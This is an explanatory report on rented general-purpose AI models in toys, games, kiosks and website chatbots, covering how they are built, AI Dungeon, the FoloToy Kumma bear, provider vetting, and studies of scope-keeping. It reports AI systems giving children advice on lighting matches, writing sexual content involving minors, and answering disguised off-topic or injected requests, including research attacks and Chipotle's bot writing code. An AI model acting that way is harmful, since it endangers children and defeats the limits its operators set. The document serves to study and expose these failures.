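# Frontier-grade AI models inside toys, games, kiosks and other minor consumer products

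## What does it mean to put a frontier model in a toy, a game or a kiosk?

Some toys, video games, ordering kiosks and automated shop assistants can hold an open conversation with their users. The companies that make these products often rent a general-purpose model, one trained to handle almost any request in language, from a firm such as OpenAI or Google instead of building an AI for the job. They give the model a character, a voice and a page or less of instructions. The firm that trains the model is the provider, and the firm that builds the toy or kiosk on it is the product maker. Renting is easier than building a narrow system, and it means that a teddy bear can run on a model that can also write software and explain tax law.

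### One question to a talking bear

Suppose a five-year-old presses a button on a toy bear and asks why the moon follows the car. After a short pause, the bear cheerfully explains that the moon is so far away that it seems to come along, and asks her what she thinks is up there. Very little of the computing behind this exchange happens inside the bear.

FoloToy, the Singapore company that makes a talking bear named Kumma, publishes instructions for running the software behind its toys on your own server. The instructions show the general design, though they do not prove what settings Kumma had when it left the factory. According to FoloToy's *Using Your Own API*, the toy is only a client that streams the child's voice over the internet to a server and plays the sound that comes back. On the server, a speech-recognition program such as OpenAI's Whisper turns the recording into text.

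The server then assembles the text the model will read. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the product maker's standing instructions. The default text in FoloToy's *Change System Prompt* begins "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI". It instructs the model to use short sentences and no lists, to assume that a remark that makes no sense was probably misheard, and not to try to end the chat. It also describes the user as someone talking over a phone, which suggests that the toy inherited the prompt from an ordinary chatbot app. A role prompt follows, describing a kind, lively companion who praises the child, uses words a five-year-old can understand and asks her opinion on each topic. The toy's opening greeting comes next, then the conversation so far, and finally the question about the moon.

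The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so every request has to include the conversation so far. FoloToy's *Role Configuration* lets the owner decide how much of it to send. The default is zero, which leaves the toy with no memory of what the child said a minute ago. ToyTalk, the research system in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), sends the 12 latest messages and a language model's running summary of the earlier conversation.

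The product sends the whole bundle to the provider through an API, a paid connection that carries requests to the provider's model and returns its answers. FoloToy's setup limits replies to 200 tokens by default (a token is a word or a piece of one) and has a randomness setting of 0.7, so the same question can get different answers. A product maker can instead run an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download and use without the provider's involvement. For that option, FoloToy's *Environment Variables* lists Gemma, a small Google model, as the default.

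An output filter may check the answer before it reaches the child. According to the guidebook of the text game AI Dungeon, the software generates several replies to each player input, so that if one fails the filter, another can replace it. A filter is one kind of guardrail, which is any instruction, filter or classifier (a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden) meant to keep a model's answers within bounds. FoloToy's list of server settings includes no output filter, though the company may well add one to the toys it sells. Providers also train their models to refuse some requests.

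Finally, a speech synthesiser turns the text into a sound file, which the bear plays. The synthesiser may come from yet another company. In May 2025, the online game Fortnite introduced a Darth Vader who talks with players. According to Fortnite (2025), the character used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, and Flash v2.5 from the voice company ElevenLabs. An ordering kiosk can use the same chain, with the restaurant's menu in the system prompt.

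### What the system prompt changes

Toys could talk long before they ran on general-purpose language models. Mattel's Hello Barbie could already recognise a child's speech, but, as *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) points out, it relied on constrained, task-specific AI, while toys such as Curio and Bondu run on language models similar to those in chatbots for adults. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025) describes the older conversational toys as limited to prewritten lines. A reviewer could read every line before the toy went on sale, and the worst the toy could do was say a harmless line at the wrong moment. A general model has no script, so a tester can only try some questions and hope they resemble the ones children will ask.

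A prompt replaces the script, and it can be short, as FoloToy's sample roles show. "Companion Bunny", a friendly character who loves children, and "Mental Arithmetic Bunny", who sets sums for a six-year-old, each take a few sentences. The entire prompt for "Compliment Bunny" is "Compliment me". The same model can play all of these roles, and most of FoloToy's examples use GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A system prompt changes what the product maker asks of the model but leaves the model's abilities in place. The model in the arithmetic rabbit can still translate French or debug a program, and its instructions keep those abilities out of the conversation only to the extent that it follows them. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, alters the model itself, but it too usually leaves much of the model's general ability intact.

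An out-of-scope request is one that falls outside the job the product was built for. It may be harmful, like asking a toy bear how to light matches, or harmless, like asking a burger kiosk about French verbs. Operational safety is a model's ability to accept requests within its assigned job and refuse those outside it. A scripted toy can't answer out-of-scope requests because it can only say the lines in its script.

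### Capability, attention and disclosure

These products are a subject of their own because they combine high capability with little attention from users and managers, and little or no disclosure of the model inside.

Capability here is relative to the product's job. A toy rabbit that sets arithmetic problems needs almost none of what even a small general model can do, and the unused abilities are still there whether or not the product maker thinks about them.

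Low attention is the least well documented of these features. A manager who would send a medical chatbot to the lawyers may approve a talking rabbit based on its price, and parents may see a talking bear as an ordinary stuffed toy. This is a reasonable suspicion, but the evidence is only a handful of cases, without any measurement of how much review such products get.

Companies vary in how clearly they disclose which model a product uses. Fortnite told players which models it used. Alilo, a Shenzhen company that makes toys for children up to six, advertises its Smart AI Bunny as running on GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but OpenAI had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The toy may reach OpenAI through a reseller or run on something else, and a parent can't find out which.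 FoloToy's software accepts models from more than a dozen services, and switching between them takes an edit to a settings file, so a toy could change models after the sale with no outward sign. The known cases probably make disclosure look better than it is, because a product whose model nobody can name is rarely discussed as an AI product.

When companies don't disclose that they share a model, they also hide their products' dependence on it. If fifty toys rent the same model, a fault in that model can appear in all fifty at once (a correlated failure). A shopper comparing two brands may be comparing the same model presented in two different ways.

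### AI Dungeon

The text game AI Dungeon had most of these features years before the talking bears. A player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a Utah startup, launched the game in December 2019 using GPT-2, an OpenAI model that anyone could download. A hundred thousand people played in the first week and more than a million within six weeks, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*.

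In June 2020 OpenAI began renting out GPT-3, a far stronger successor, in a private beta. OpenAI (2020) limited access to approved customers and uses, and reported tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme alone. Latitude, one of the approved customers, spent several weeks working with OpenAI to fine-tune a version of GPT-3 on adventure stories. It added this version, called Dragon, to AI Dungeon in July, and in the launch post it promised "one of the most powerful AI models in the world". Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) reported in August that access cost $10 a month, so anyone who paid could use a model that OpenAI otherwise restricted.

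Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder, wrote on Twitter on 2 August 2020 that a number of people were using AI Dungeon to test GPT-3 (nickwalton00, 2020). He said that when players began with a prompt of their own, the older GPT-2 wrote the first reply, "to prevent backdoor access to the OpenAI API". One buyer objected that he had paid for GPT-3 and that nobody had told him this. Marcus and Davis (2020) also used the game for testing. They explain in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* that OpenAI refused them access, so they tried out their puzzles on AI Dungeon before a colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran 157 of them on GPT-3 itself. They kept only the puzzles that the game had failed, and many address the reader as "you" because the game worked better that way.

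The game did let people use GPT-3 without direct access, but only in a limited way. After the first reply, nearly the whole game ran on GPT-3, but this version was tuned for adventures, had some words disabled and received only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story. The game's marginal risk, meaning the risk a product adds beyond what people could already do without it, looks small, since the users on record wanted to test the model's common sense. This route to GPT-3 mattered only while access was scarce, and OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list in November 2021. Still, OpenAI's restriction on direct access did not cover a game that it had itself approved.

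OpenAI was similarly lax about content. Its launch announcement, as updated in September 2020, said that open-ended applications were especially susceptible to misuse and that every product had to be reviewed before going live. AI Dungeon was about as open-ended as an application can be. Yet OpenAI did not require Latitude to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, as it did most customers, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Exposure, the total contact people have with a product, counted in users, conversations or hours, was not trivial either. The game had more than 20,000 players a day, according to OpenAI's website.

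Wired reported that in April 2021 a new monitoring system at OpenAI found players whose words led the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and that OpenAI demanded immediate action. Latitude switched on a filter late that month. The filter wrongly flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and the company planned to have staff read flagged stories, including private ones. Players learned of the filter only when they ran into it, and Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* quotes Latitude's admission that "we did not communicate this test to the Community in advance". The game's rating in Google's app store, once 4.8, fell to 2.6.

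Accounts differ on who raised the alarm. In *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to AI Dungeon players, Latitude writes that it learned of the stories in early 2021 and was the one to contact OpenAI. Wired was writing within days of the events but relied on OpenAI for this point, and Latitude was trying to repair its reputation, so neither account is conclusive. More importantly, both accounts indicate that the game itself produced some of the material. Wired found that players had warned from the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and Latitude later acknowledged unsafe material both in its own fine-tuning data and in the underlying OpenAI model. Latitude had banned some people for text that the model wrote.

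In August 2021, Latitude stopped reading players' private stories and announced a new arrangement with OpenAI. Under the arrangement, quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021), when a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, one of Latitude's own models would answer instead and the game would continue. The filter now protected OpenAI's model, while what the player could get from the game depended on Latitude.

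### How far "frontier-grade" fits

A frontier-grade model is a general-purpose model that was the strongest publicly available, or close to it, when the product launched. AI Dungeon in July 2020 fits this definition well, although the game was one of the few ways the public could use GPT-3.

The better-known recent cases fit less well. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, by Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, reported that FoloToy's bear, Kumma, gave testers advice on finding and lighting matches. Kumma used GPT-4o, which had been OpenAI's leading general model in 2024, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the report was published. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy's access, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Fortnite's Darth Vader used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a light model that Google built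 for speed and low cost and that was never near the top of its range. Alilo advertises a "mini" model. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, has since given outside developers a tool for building their own talking characters, which runs on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, according to Palumbo's *Fortnite UEFN Gets AI-Powered NPC Conversations*. Product makers have good reason to choose lighter models, since a talking bear has to answer within a few seconds and each answer costs money.

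GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are both well behind the strongest models of December 2026, so most of the evidence about minor products concerns earlier or lighter models and does not carry over directly to current ones. A newer model may follow its instructions better, in which case a toy bought today would fail less often than the old failures suggest. It may also give far more help to a person who does get past the instructions, so the old incidents are a poor guide to how bad the worst case could be. Capability also rises in products whose makers always buy the cheaper models. The light models of 2026 can do a great deal that GPT-3 could not, and OpenAI thought GPT-3 was powerful enough in 2020 to limit access to it.

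## Who checks the model before it reaches the shelf?

In 2020, Latitude had to get OpenAI's approval to put GPT-3 in a game. In 2026, a toymaker can open an account with a credit card and pay a small fraction of a cent for each reply. This makes a general model the easy choice for a cheap product, and it means the product goes through few required checks on what it does.

### Why a cheap toy gets a general model

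A company that wanted a narrow model for its talking bear would have to collect suitable conversations, hire people who can train a model on them and pay for the computing before it sold any toys. If it rents a general model instead, the provider has already paid those costs and charges only for use.

That charge has fallen steeply. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured how the cost of reaching a fixed score on standard tests changed over time. In March 2023, getting GPT-4's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, required paying for GPT-4 itself, at $37.50 per million tokens (a blend of its input and output prices). By February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which supplied Darth Vader's lines in Fortnite a few months later, scored slightly higher for $0.18 per million tokens. Across six tests, the price of a given score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per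 year.

The higher figures probably overstate the trend. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates the fall at very roughly five to ten times a year and acknowledges that the earlier analysis was unusually exposed to models that do well specifically on benchmarks. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also seem more brittle than their scores suggest, which matters for toys because children's questions are unlike those in benchmarks.

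LLM prices kept falling in 2026. In June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model for cheap uses, at $1 per million tokens sent and $6 per million returned. It cut both prices by 80% at the end of July (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). The model's successor, GPT-6 Luna, arrived in September at $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*).

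These sums are tiny for a toy. Suppose each exchange sends 1,000 tokens of instructions and conversation and returns 200, FoloToy's default limit. At the September price, a reply costs two-hundredths of a cent, and a child who asks fifty questions a day costs the company about $3.65 a year. At GPT-4's launch prices in March 2023, $30 per million tokens sent and $60 per million returned, the same use would have cost about $770. Speech recognition and the synthetic voice are extra, and may well cost more than the language model. Still, Alilo charges $4.99 a month, or about $60 a year, for the chatbot in its rabbit, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

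The same connection also serves any feature the company adds later. Bedtime stories, sums and French vocabulary need different instructions but no new engineering. Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that a plush bunny on sale in Britain in autumn 2026 was advertised as offering live conversation in 66 languages. Presumably the toymaker didn't pay to develop this, because the model already supported the languages and the seller only had to mention them on the listing.

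So the product maker never really decides how capable its toy should be. A model that could do less would cost it more.

### What each company leaves to the next

A provider tests its model before release, but it can't test a toy that hasn't been built yet. OpenAI holds the toymaker responsible for making the toy safe for children. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* quotes OpenAI's earlier explanation that companies using its models have to "keep minors safe" and shield them from graphic self-harm and from sexual or violent content.

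The toymaker has some reason to think that much of the checking is already done. It has rented a model that a famous company trained to refuse many harmful requests, and the finished toy will probably give polite answers to a few polite questions. It is unclear how many toymakers reason this way, because they seldom explain publicly what they relied on.

Retailers rely in turn on the seller. When campaigners challenged Amazon over AI toys in November 2026, a spokesperson replied that it requires products from third-party sellers "to comply with applicable laws and regulations". That rule applies to sellers and doesn't involve anyone at Amazon testing a toy's conversation. In December the company announced a pre-sale screening process for AI toys, according to Toy News Online's *Amazon Pulls AI-Powered Toys From Digital Shelves* (2026). Some problems were visible without switching a toy on.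 The campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, and Daily Voice reports that many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three while the age setting on the same page read 16 to 18. One bunny advertised for three-year-olds could link to ChatGPT, although OpenAI's terms bar anyone under 13 from using it.

The last person in the chain is a parent or grandparent who assumes a large shop wouldn't sell a toy for three-year-olds that nobody had tried out.

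### How much do small makers test?

There is very little public evidence on how makers of AI toys test them before launch. No published survey records how many makers test the toys' conversation, what they ask or how long they spend. Mortimer reports that campaigners found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. Some of those makers may have tested their toys without publishing the results, since small companies have little reason to publish them. US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to toy companies to ask what safeguards they had. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, reports that a further letter urged the chief executives to publish their answers and more information about their "safety testing regimes".

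Most of the publicly documented reviews began after somebody complained. FoloToy announced an internal audit after testers from the consumer group PIRG published what Kumma had told them about matches and sex. OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children* quotes FoloToy's marketing director on the audit's scope: "model safety alignment, content-filtering systems, data-protection processes, and child-interaction safeguards". It would be sensible to review the same things before launch. Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review", but PIRG found a year later that the rabbit's guardrails still broke down. The campaign group Alliance 4 Children found the fault in the 66-language bunny, and Amazon began removing the toy after Mortimer's newspaper asked about it.

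In all three cases an outside group caught the problem after the toy had gone on sale. Makers may catch other faults before launch, but those don't make the news, so outside testing is the only checking the public can see. Providers' terms make that testing awkward. Torney (2025), in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, pointed out that OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "unsolicited safety testing" and that Meta's AI terms forbade users to override its safety filters. A tester who opens a developer account has agreed to such terms, though one who buys a bear in a shop may not have.

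### Fifteen minutes to build a bear

In a report published on 2 March 2026, R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich described what happened when PIRG opened developer accounts with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic.

PIRG's testers sought access to AI models from five companies. Only Anthropic asked how they intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The other four asked "no substantive vetting questions", according to Landymore, and wanted only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. PIRG then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes.

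PIRG tested only sign-up. Its bears never went on sale, so the experiment didn't show whether a provider would have noticed a real toy from its traffic after a month. Quick access isn't damning in itself, since it is what the providers sell and it also helps a florist who wants a chatbot for her website. Four of the five providers, however, didn't ask at sign-up whether the product was for children. Asking wouldn't stop a company that is willing to lie, but an honest toymaker would answer truthfully, and the provider would then know which accounts serve children and could look at those more closely. Cross told Futurism that if she ran an AI company, she would want at least a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for kids.

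PIRG also looked for toys that advertise leading models. It found more than 20 that ran on OpenAI's models, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, and at least five whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini. Both counts may include toys whose sellers name a well-known model to boost sales but don't use it, and they may miss toys whose sellers name no model.

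Some AI toys are made for children too young to use the model providers' own chatbots. In March 2026 OpenAI, Meta and xAI barred children under 13 from their chatbots, and Anthropic barred anyone under 18. The limit for ChatGPT was still 13 in November. Yet OpenAI lets toymakers use the same technology in products for much younger children, provided that the toymakers take care of safety. Google forbids developers to use Gemini in products meant for minors, but it didn't ask PIRG during sign-up whether its product was meant for them. Enforcing the ban therefore depends on Google finding the toys later, and PIRG found five by looking online.

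There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's arrangement, provided the toymaker adds safeguards. ChatGPT will discuss almost anything with whoever is typing, while a toymaker can add narrow instructions, an output filter and an app that shows parents the conversation. A four-year-old might be safer with a well-made toy than with an older sibling's ChatGPT account. But OpenAI collected nothing at sign-up that would show whether the toymaker had added these safeguards. Cross goes further, objecting that OpenAI and its rivals had not released child-safe versions of their own chatbots, yet expected small companies to make one from the adult version. In her view they are "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away". *AI chatbots aren't for kids* (Park, 2026), a mailing to PIRG's supporters, makes the same complaint about companies that "outsource something as important as child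 safety".

OpenAI replied to PIRG that minors deserve strong protections and that its policies prohibit any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise people under 18. It said that these rules apply to every developer who uses the API, that it takes action against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers "to help ensure our services are not used to harm minors".

Even if all of this is true, it happens only after the toy is on sale, because a classifier can only examine conversations that are already taking place. Unlike a shop or a parent, OpenAI receives the system prompt with every request from a toy. A prompt that asks for words a five-year-old can understand strongly suggests that the user is a young child, so OpenAI could in principle find the toymakers among its customers by searching for such prompts, without having to ask them. Whether it does so is not public.

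### FoloToy after the suspension

The FoloToy case shows how this enforcement works in practice. The consumer group PIRG bought the company's AI teddy bear, Kumma, talked to it and published its findings in November 2025. Within days, OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to GPT-4o. "I can confirm we've suspended this developer for violating our policies," a representative told PIRG, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*. OpenAI has not said whether its own classifiers had detected anything before PIRG published.

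FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and began an audit. Daily Voice reports that the halt was temporary. By late December, PIRG said the company had changed the bear after the audit, according to The National (2025).

It was much less clear which model the bear now ran on. In March 2026 FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, a newer generation than the one it had lost access to. When PIRG asked, OpenAI said FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore considers several explanations. FoloToy's claim may have been false. The company may have opened a new account under another name, which would have been easy given what PIRG had just learned about sign-up. It may have been running one of OpenAI's open-weight models, though that would not be GPT-5.1. Or it may have gone through a reseller with its own OpenAI account. OpenAI did not say anything that would narrow these down.

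An outsider with the bear in hand can't tell which model it uses either. The toy only contacts a server, so a parent who monitors the home network sees that connection and nothing beyond it. Asking the bear doesn't help, because with FoloToy's default prompt, a model from almost any company would probably tell a child that it was ChatGPT.

Suspension is also a weaker penalty than it sounds, because a toymaker can switch models. FoloToy's software already worked with many other services, and a company that no provider will accept can download an open-weight model instead. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and a talking bear doesn't need the best model of either kind. A toymaker that moves to an open-weight model loses some convenience and has to find a server, but then no model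 provider monitors its traffic or can cut it off. Suspension could therefore leave children less protected than before, unless the toymaker has improved its own safeguards.

FoloToy appears to have fixed its Kumma bear. When PIRG tested the bear again in 2026, it cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats. Pendley (2026) notes in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that it was by then less clear which model the bear used. FoloToy might have switched to a model that follows instructions better, written a better prompt or added a filter, so a rival that wanted to copy the fix would not know which change to make. Cross argues that there is a public interest in people knowing which model they are talking to. In this case, disclosure would also have shown other toymakers what works.

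### A toy that changes after the sale

Pendley, a trial lawyer who works on children's online safety, points out that the bear a grandparent buys in November may be a substantially different product by February. A November laboratory test showing that the bear's eyes don't come off still applies in February, because the eyes haven't changed. But the bear's conversation comes from a server, and at least two companies can change it without touching the toy.

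The toymaker can change the model, as FoloToy did, and falling prices give it a reason to. A company that built its toy on GPT-5.6 Luna at the launch price in June 2026 could have cut its model bill by about 90% by moving to GPT-6 Luna in September. A careless company would make the switch by editing a line in a settings file and asking the toy a few questions, instead of first repeating all its tests as a careful company would.

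The provider can also change the model, even if the toymaker does nothing. According to TrustList's *Gemini API reroutes 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash calls from 1 December*, Google planned to start answering requests for two of its older models with newer ones on 1 December 2026. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash would go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and requests for 2.5 Pro would go to 3.8 Flash, at the new models' prices. Both replacements include changes that can break existing software. A toy tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the autumn could therefore have been using a different model by Christmas, or have stopped working, while its maker's settings still named the old one.

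Providers have good reasons to retire models, since old ones take up computers that could run better ones, and the replacement may be safer. But the toymaker wrote and tested its prompt with the old model, and a new one may interpret the same instructions differently. For instance, it may treat "be playful and never end the chat" as a reason to go along with a game that the old model would have declined. The only way to find out is to test it. Even if the model hasn't changed, one round of questions is limited evidence, because the same toy can refuse a request one day and grant it the next.

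Pendley proposes a new safety evaluation whenever a toymaker switches providers, adds conversational abilities or changes its content-filtering software. The toymaker would arrange and pay for it with the provider's cooperation, and independent testers would evaluate significant changes. She compares this to retesting a stuffed animal after its material changes, which few people would object to. The proposal puts the duty on the company that profits from the toy and can alter it. It would also cost small toymakers far more than the model does and probably drive some of them out of the business, an outcome Pendley might accept.

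Her examples are all changes that the toymaker makes, so they leave out the Gemini replacement, the kind of change a toymaker is most likely to miss. An open-weight model avoids this problem because the downloaded files don't change until the toymaker replaces them, but then only the toymaker is left to notice when something goes wrong. With a rented model, a duty to retest works only if the provider must also give notice that reaches the toymaker. If the toymaker buys access through a reseller, the provider may not know that the toy exists.

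## Can a general model be held to a small job?

A product maker that rents a general model usually relies on the system prompt to keep the model to its job. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well this works on hundreds of simulated assistants and some chatbots that real businesses run. Models mostly refuse blunt off-topic questions but often answer ones that look like part of the job.

### Exam questions for a bank assistant

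*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "operational safety" and a test to measure it. A model can fail by answering requests it should refuse or by turning away ones it should accept. For example, a burger kiosk that refused every request would stay on topic but couldn't take orders.

The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and a scheduler of medical appointments. Each prompt described the assistant's role, what it could and couldn't do, how to resist manipulation and what to say to an out-of-scope request, with examples. These prompts were far more careful than "Compliment me", FoloToy's entire prompt for one of its toy rabbits, so ordinary products may well do worse than these assistants did.

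Lei and colleagues then tested 20 open-weight models in the 21 roles. Each assistant got 50 questions that belonged to its job and 3,351 that plainly didn't, taken from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. It also got the same exam questions after another language model rewrote them to look like the assistant's usual work.

The largest model in the test was Alibaba's Qwen-3 235B, which has 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It accepted 99.05% of the in-scope requests. It refused 99.32% of the plain out-of-scope requests but only 28.70% of the disguised ones, for an average refusal rate of 64.01%. The overall score, 77.77, is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average refusal rate. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average, which would be 81.53, so a model can't earn a high score by accepting every request.

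Meta's Llama-3.3 70B refused only 4.21% of the disguised requests. Mistral's 24B model refused 76.44% of them, but it also refused more than a quarter of the requests it should have accepted. After Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources helper, had answered one disguised question, its refusal rate on plain ones fell from 99.60% to 52.99%. Testers of talking toys have seen guardrails weaken similarly over long conversations.

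All of these exam questions were harmless. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control and may also answer harmful ones. This is plausible, but their test doesn't establish it. Providers train models separately to refuse dangerous requests, so a bank's assistant might answer a question about anatomy and still refuse to help with a weapon.

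The test also works better for kiosks than for toy bears. A restaurant can list what its kiosk is for, but the maker of a child's companion can't easily say where the toy's job ends, because it is supposed to talk about the moon, dinosaurs and why the neighbour's dog died.

Lei and colleagues also tested a simple fix, which adds a reminder after each user message telling the model to go back to its system prompt. This raised Llama-3.3's score from 53.92 to 94.99. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's light models, the reminder raised refusals of disguised requests from 37.32% to 93.81%, but acceptance of proper requests fell from 96.67% to 56.57%. At that rate, a kiosk would turn away more than four in ten customers who made proper requests. Because the effect varies by model, a maker has to test the reminder on its own.

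### Do newer models keep to the rules?

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and providers have since replaced most of them. Later studies used different tests, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with Lei and colleagues' scores, and some appear to contradict each other.

Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *PluralisticBehaviorSuite*, wrote 300 sets of company rules for 30 industries and put them in the system prompts of six models. When a user asked directly for something the rules prohibited, the models clearly broke the rules in 0.2% to 3.9% of cases. Asking a few permitted questions first made little difference for most models. But an automated attacker that adapted its approach over up to seven turns, using up to five strategies for each rule, got GPT-4o to break 25.1% of the rules and Qwen3-8B to break 84.4%.

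The results in *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sound much worse. Its simulated company chatbots answered more than 95% of plainly permitted requests but refused only 13% to 40% of plainly forbidden ones. Much of the difference from Varshney and colleagues' results probably comes from the scoring. Suppose a carmaker forbids its chatbot to mention rivals, and a customer asks how the company's car compares with a rival's. If the chatbot praised its own company's car without mentioning the other, Varshney and colleagues would find no broken rule, but Choi and colleagues would count a failure because the chatbot gave a substantive answer instead of refusing. The chatbots therefore did not necessarily break the rules in all of the remaining 60% to 87% of cases.

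In June 2026, *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on requests that involve several rules at once. In one example, someone with diabetes asks a chatbot about a lunch option. The chatbot may describe the product but may not give personal medical advice, so it should answer half of the question and decline the rest. Five models made errors in 2.42% to 4.15% of cases when the rules were tested one at a time, and in 15.89% to 49.33% when a request combined two or more rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best of the nine models in the full comparison, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worst.

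Liu and colleagues chose requests that were likely to cause trouble, so a kiosk wouldn't fail this often in ordinary use. Questions written from the same rules by a simpler method led to errors in only about 4% of cases. Still, requests that combine rules aren't rare. They made up 47.6% of 1,000 hand-labelled cases from deployed chatbots, and were about three times as likely to go wrong. The researchers also put 30 of their difficult requests to each of three American city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and 44 of the 90 answers were wrong.

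### Chatbots on ordinary websites

A small shop that wants a chatbot usually installs a plug-in, a ready-made component that connects its website to a rented model. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 of these plug-ins. A search of a public archive of web pages found them on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. Most of the sites were small, but some belonged to local governments, universities and international airports.

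The owners clearly wanted narrow chatbots. The researchers recovered the instructions for 219 chatbots that used the most popular plug-in, and 97% included a rule to reject questions outside the chatbot's scope. About three-quarters were minor variations on a standard template.

Eight of the plug-ins, used by about 8,000 sites, had a design flaw that let a visitor's text reach the model with more authority than it should have had. Providers train models to give a business's instructions priority over a visitor's, and the flaw weakened this protection. It made unintended behaviour, such as writing code, three to eight times as likely. In controlled trials with 11 commercial models, attempts to make a chatbot do unauthorised work succeeded 25% to 100% of the time with the flaw and 0% to 25% without it.

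When the researchers removed the flaw and used a prompt that clearly told the chatbot to stick to its role, none of the 11 models wrote code for them. Their attempts were simple, and a more persistent person might have succeeded, but the result suggests that a current model can often keep to a small job if the software around it is sound. However, the same clear prompts gave little protection to chatbots that could also take actions, such as sending a notification to the company's staff.

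Kaya and colleagues also provide some rare evidence of how closely small businesses watch these products. They checked 200 randomly chosen sites and found a visible chatbot on 162, but 37 of these chatbots didn't work, 13 of them because the owner's OpenAI account had run out of credit. An owner who hasn't noticed that the chatbot has stopped working is unlikely to be reading its conversations.

The flaw had gone unnoticed for nearly two years before the researchers reported it to the makers of the eight plug-ins in October 2024. Four makers replied within three days. The maker of the most popular plug-in fixed the flaw by December and added a ban on coding to its standard instructions, probably because users had reported abuse. Another maker kept the flaw because some customers' set-ups depended on it, but added a warning to the logs.

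### The burrito bot that wrote Python

People also wanted coding help from Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering assistant. In March 2026, developers discovered that Pepper would answer complex programming questions and write new Python code. Two developers, Maksim Soltan and Rob Dezendorf, then built software that let people use it from outside Chipotle's website, and Dezendorf added it to a coding tool he called ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle soon changed the product to stop this, according to Wright (2026), in *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*.

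It isn't clear which general model, if any, the developers were using. Wright reports that Pepper, which dates from 2020, ran on Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPSoft, and contrasts it with newer customer-service bots that run on ChatGPT. A system built only to take burrito orders couldn't have written Python, so somebody had presumably connected a general model to Pepper since 2020, but Wright doesn't name one.

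The lawyers Wright interviewed thought it highly unlikely that ChipotlAI Max broke the main US law against computer hacking, since Pepper was free and open to the public. Joseph DeMarco, a privacy and cybercrime specialist, saw no hacking or password-guessing in it and compared it to "taking too many free samples at the Costco cheese spread display". Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College, thought Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use but would struggle to show damages, because the activity hardly affected its costs. She thought Dezendorf's public invitation to do the same to other companies' chatbots was riskier, because it could be used as evidence of intent in a hacking case. Dezendorf told Wright that it was "definitely not legal".

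The added risk was tiny, because anyone could already get help with Python from an ordinary chatbot. The case matters more as evidence about supervision. A large company ran an ordering assistant with an ability it had no use for, and members of the public were the ones who drew attention to it.

### Scripts and small models

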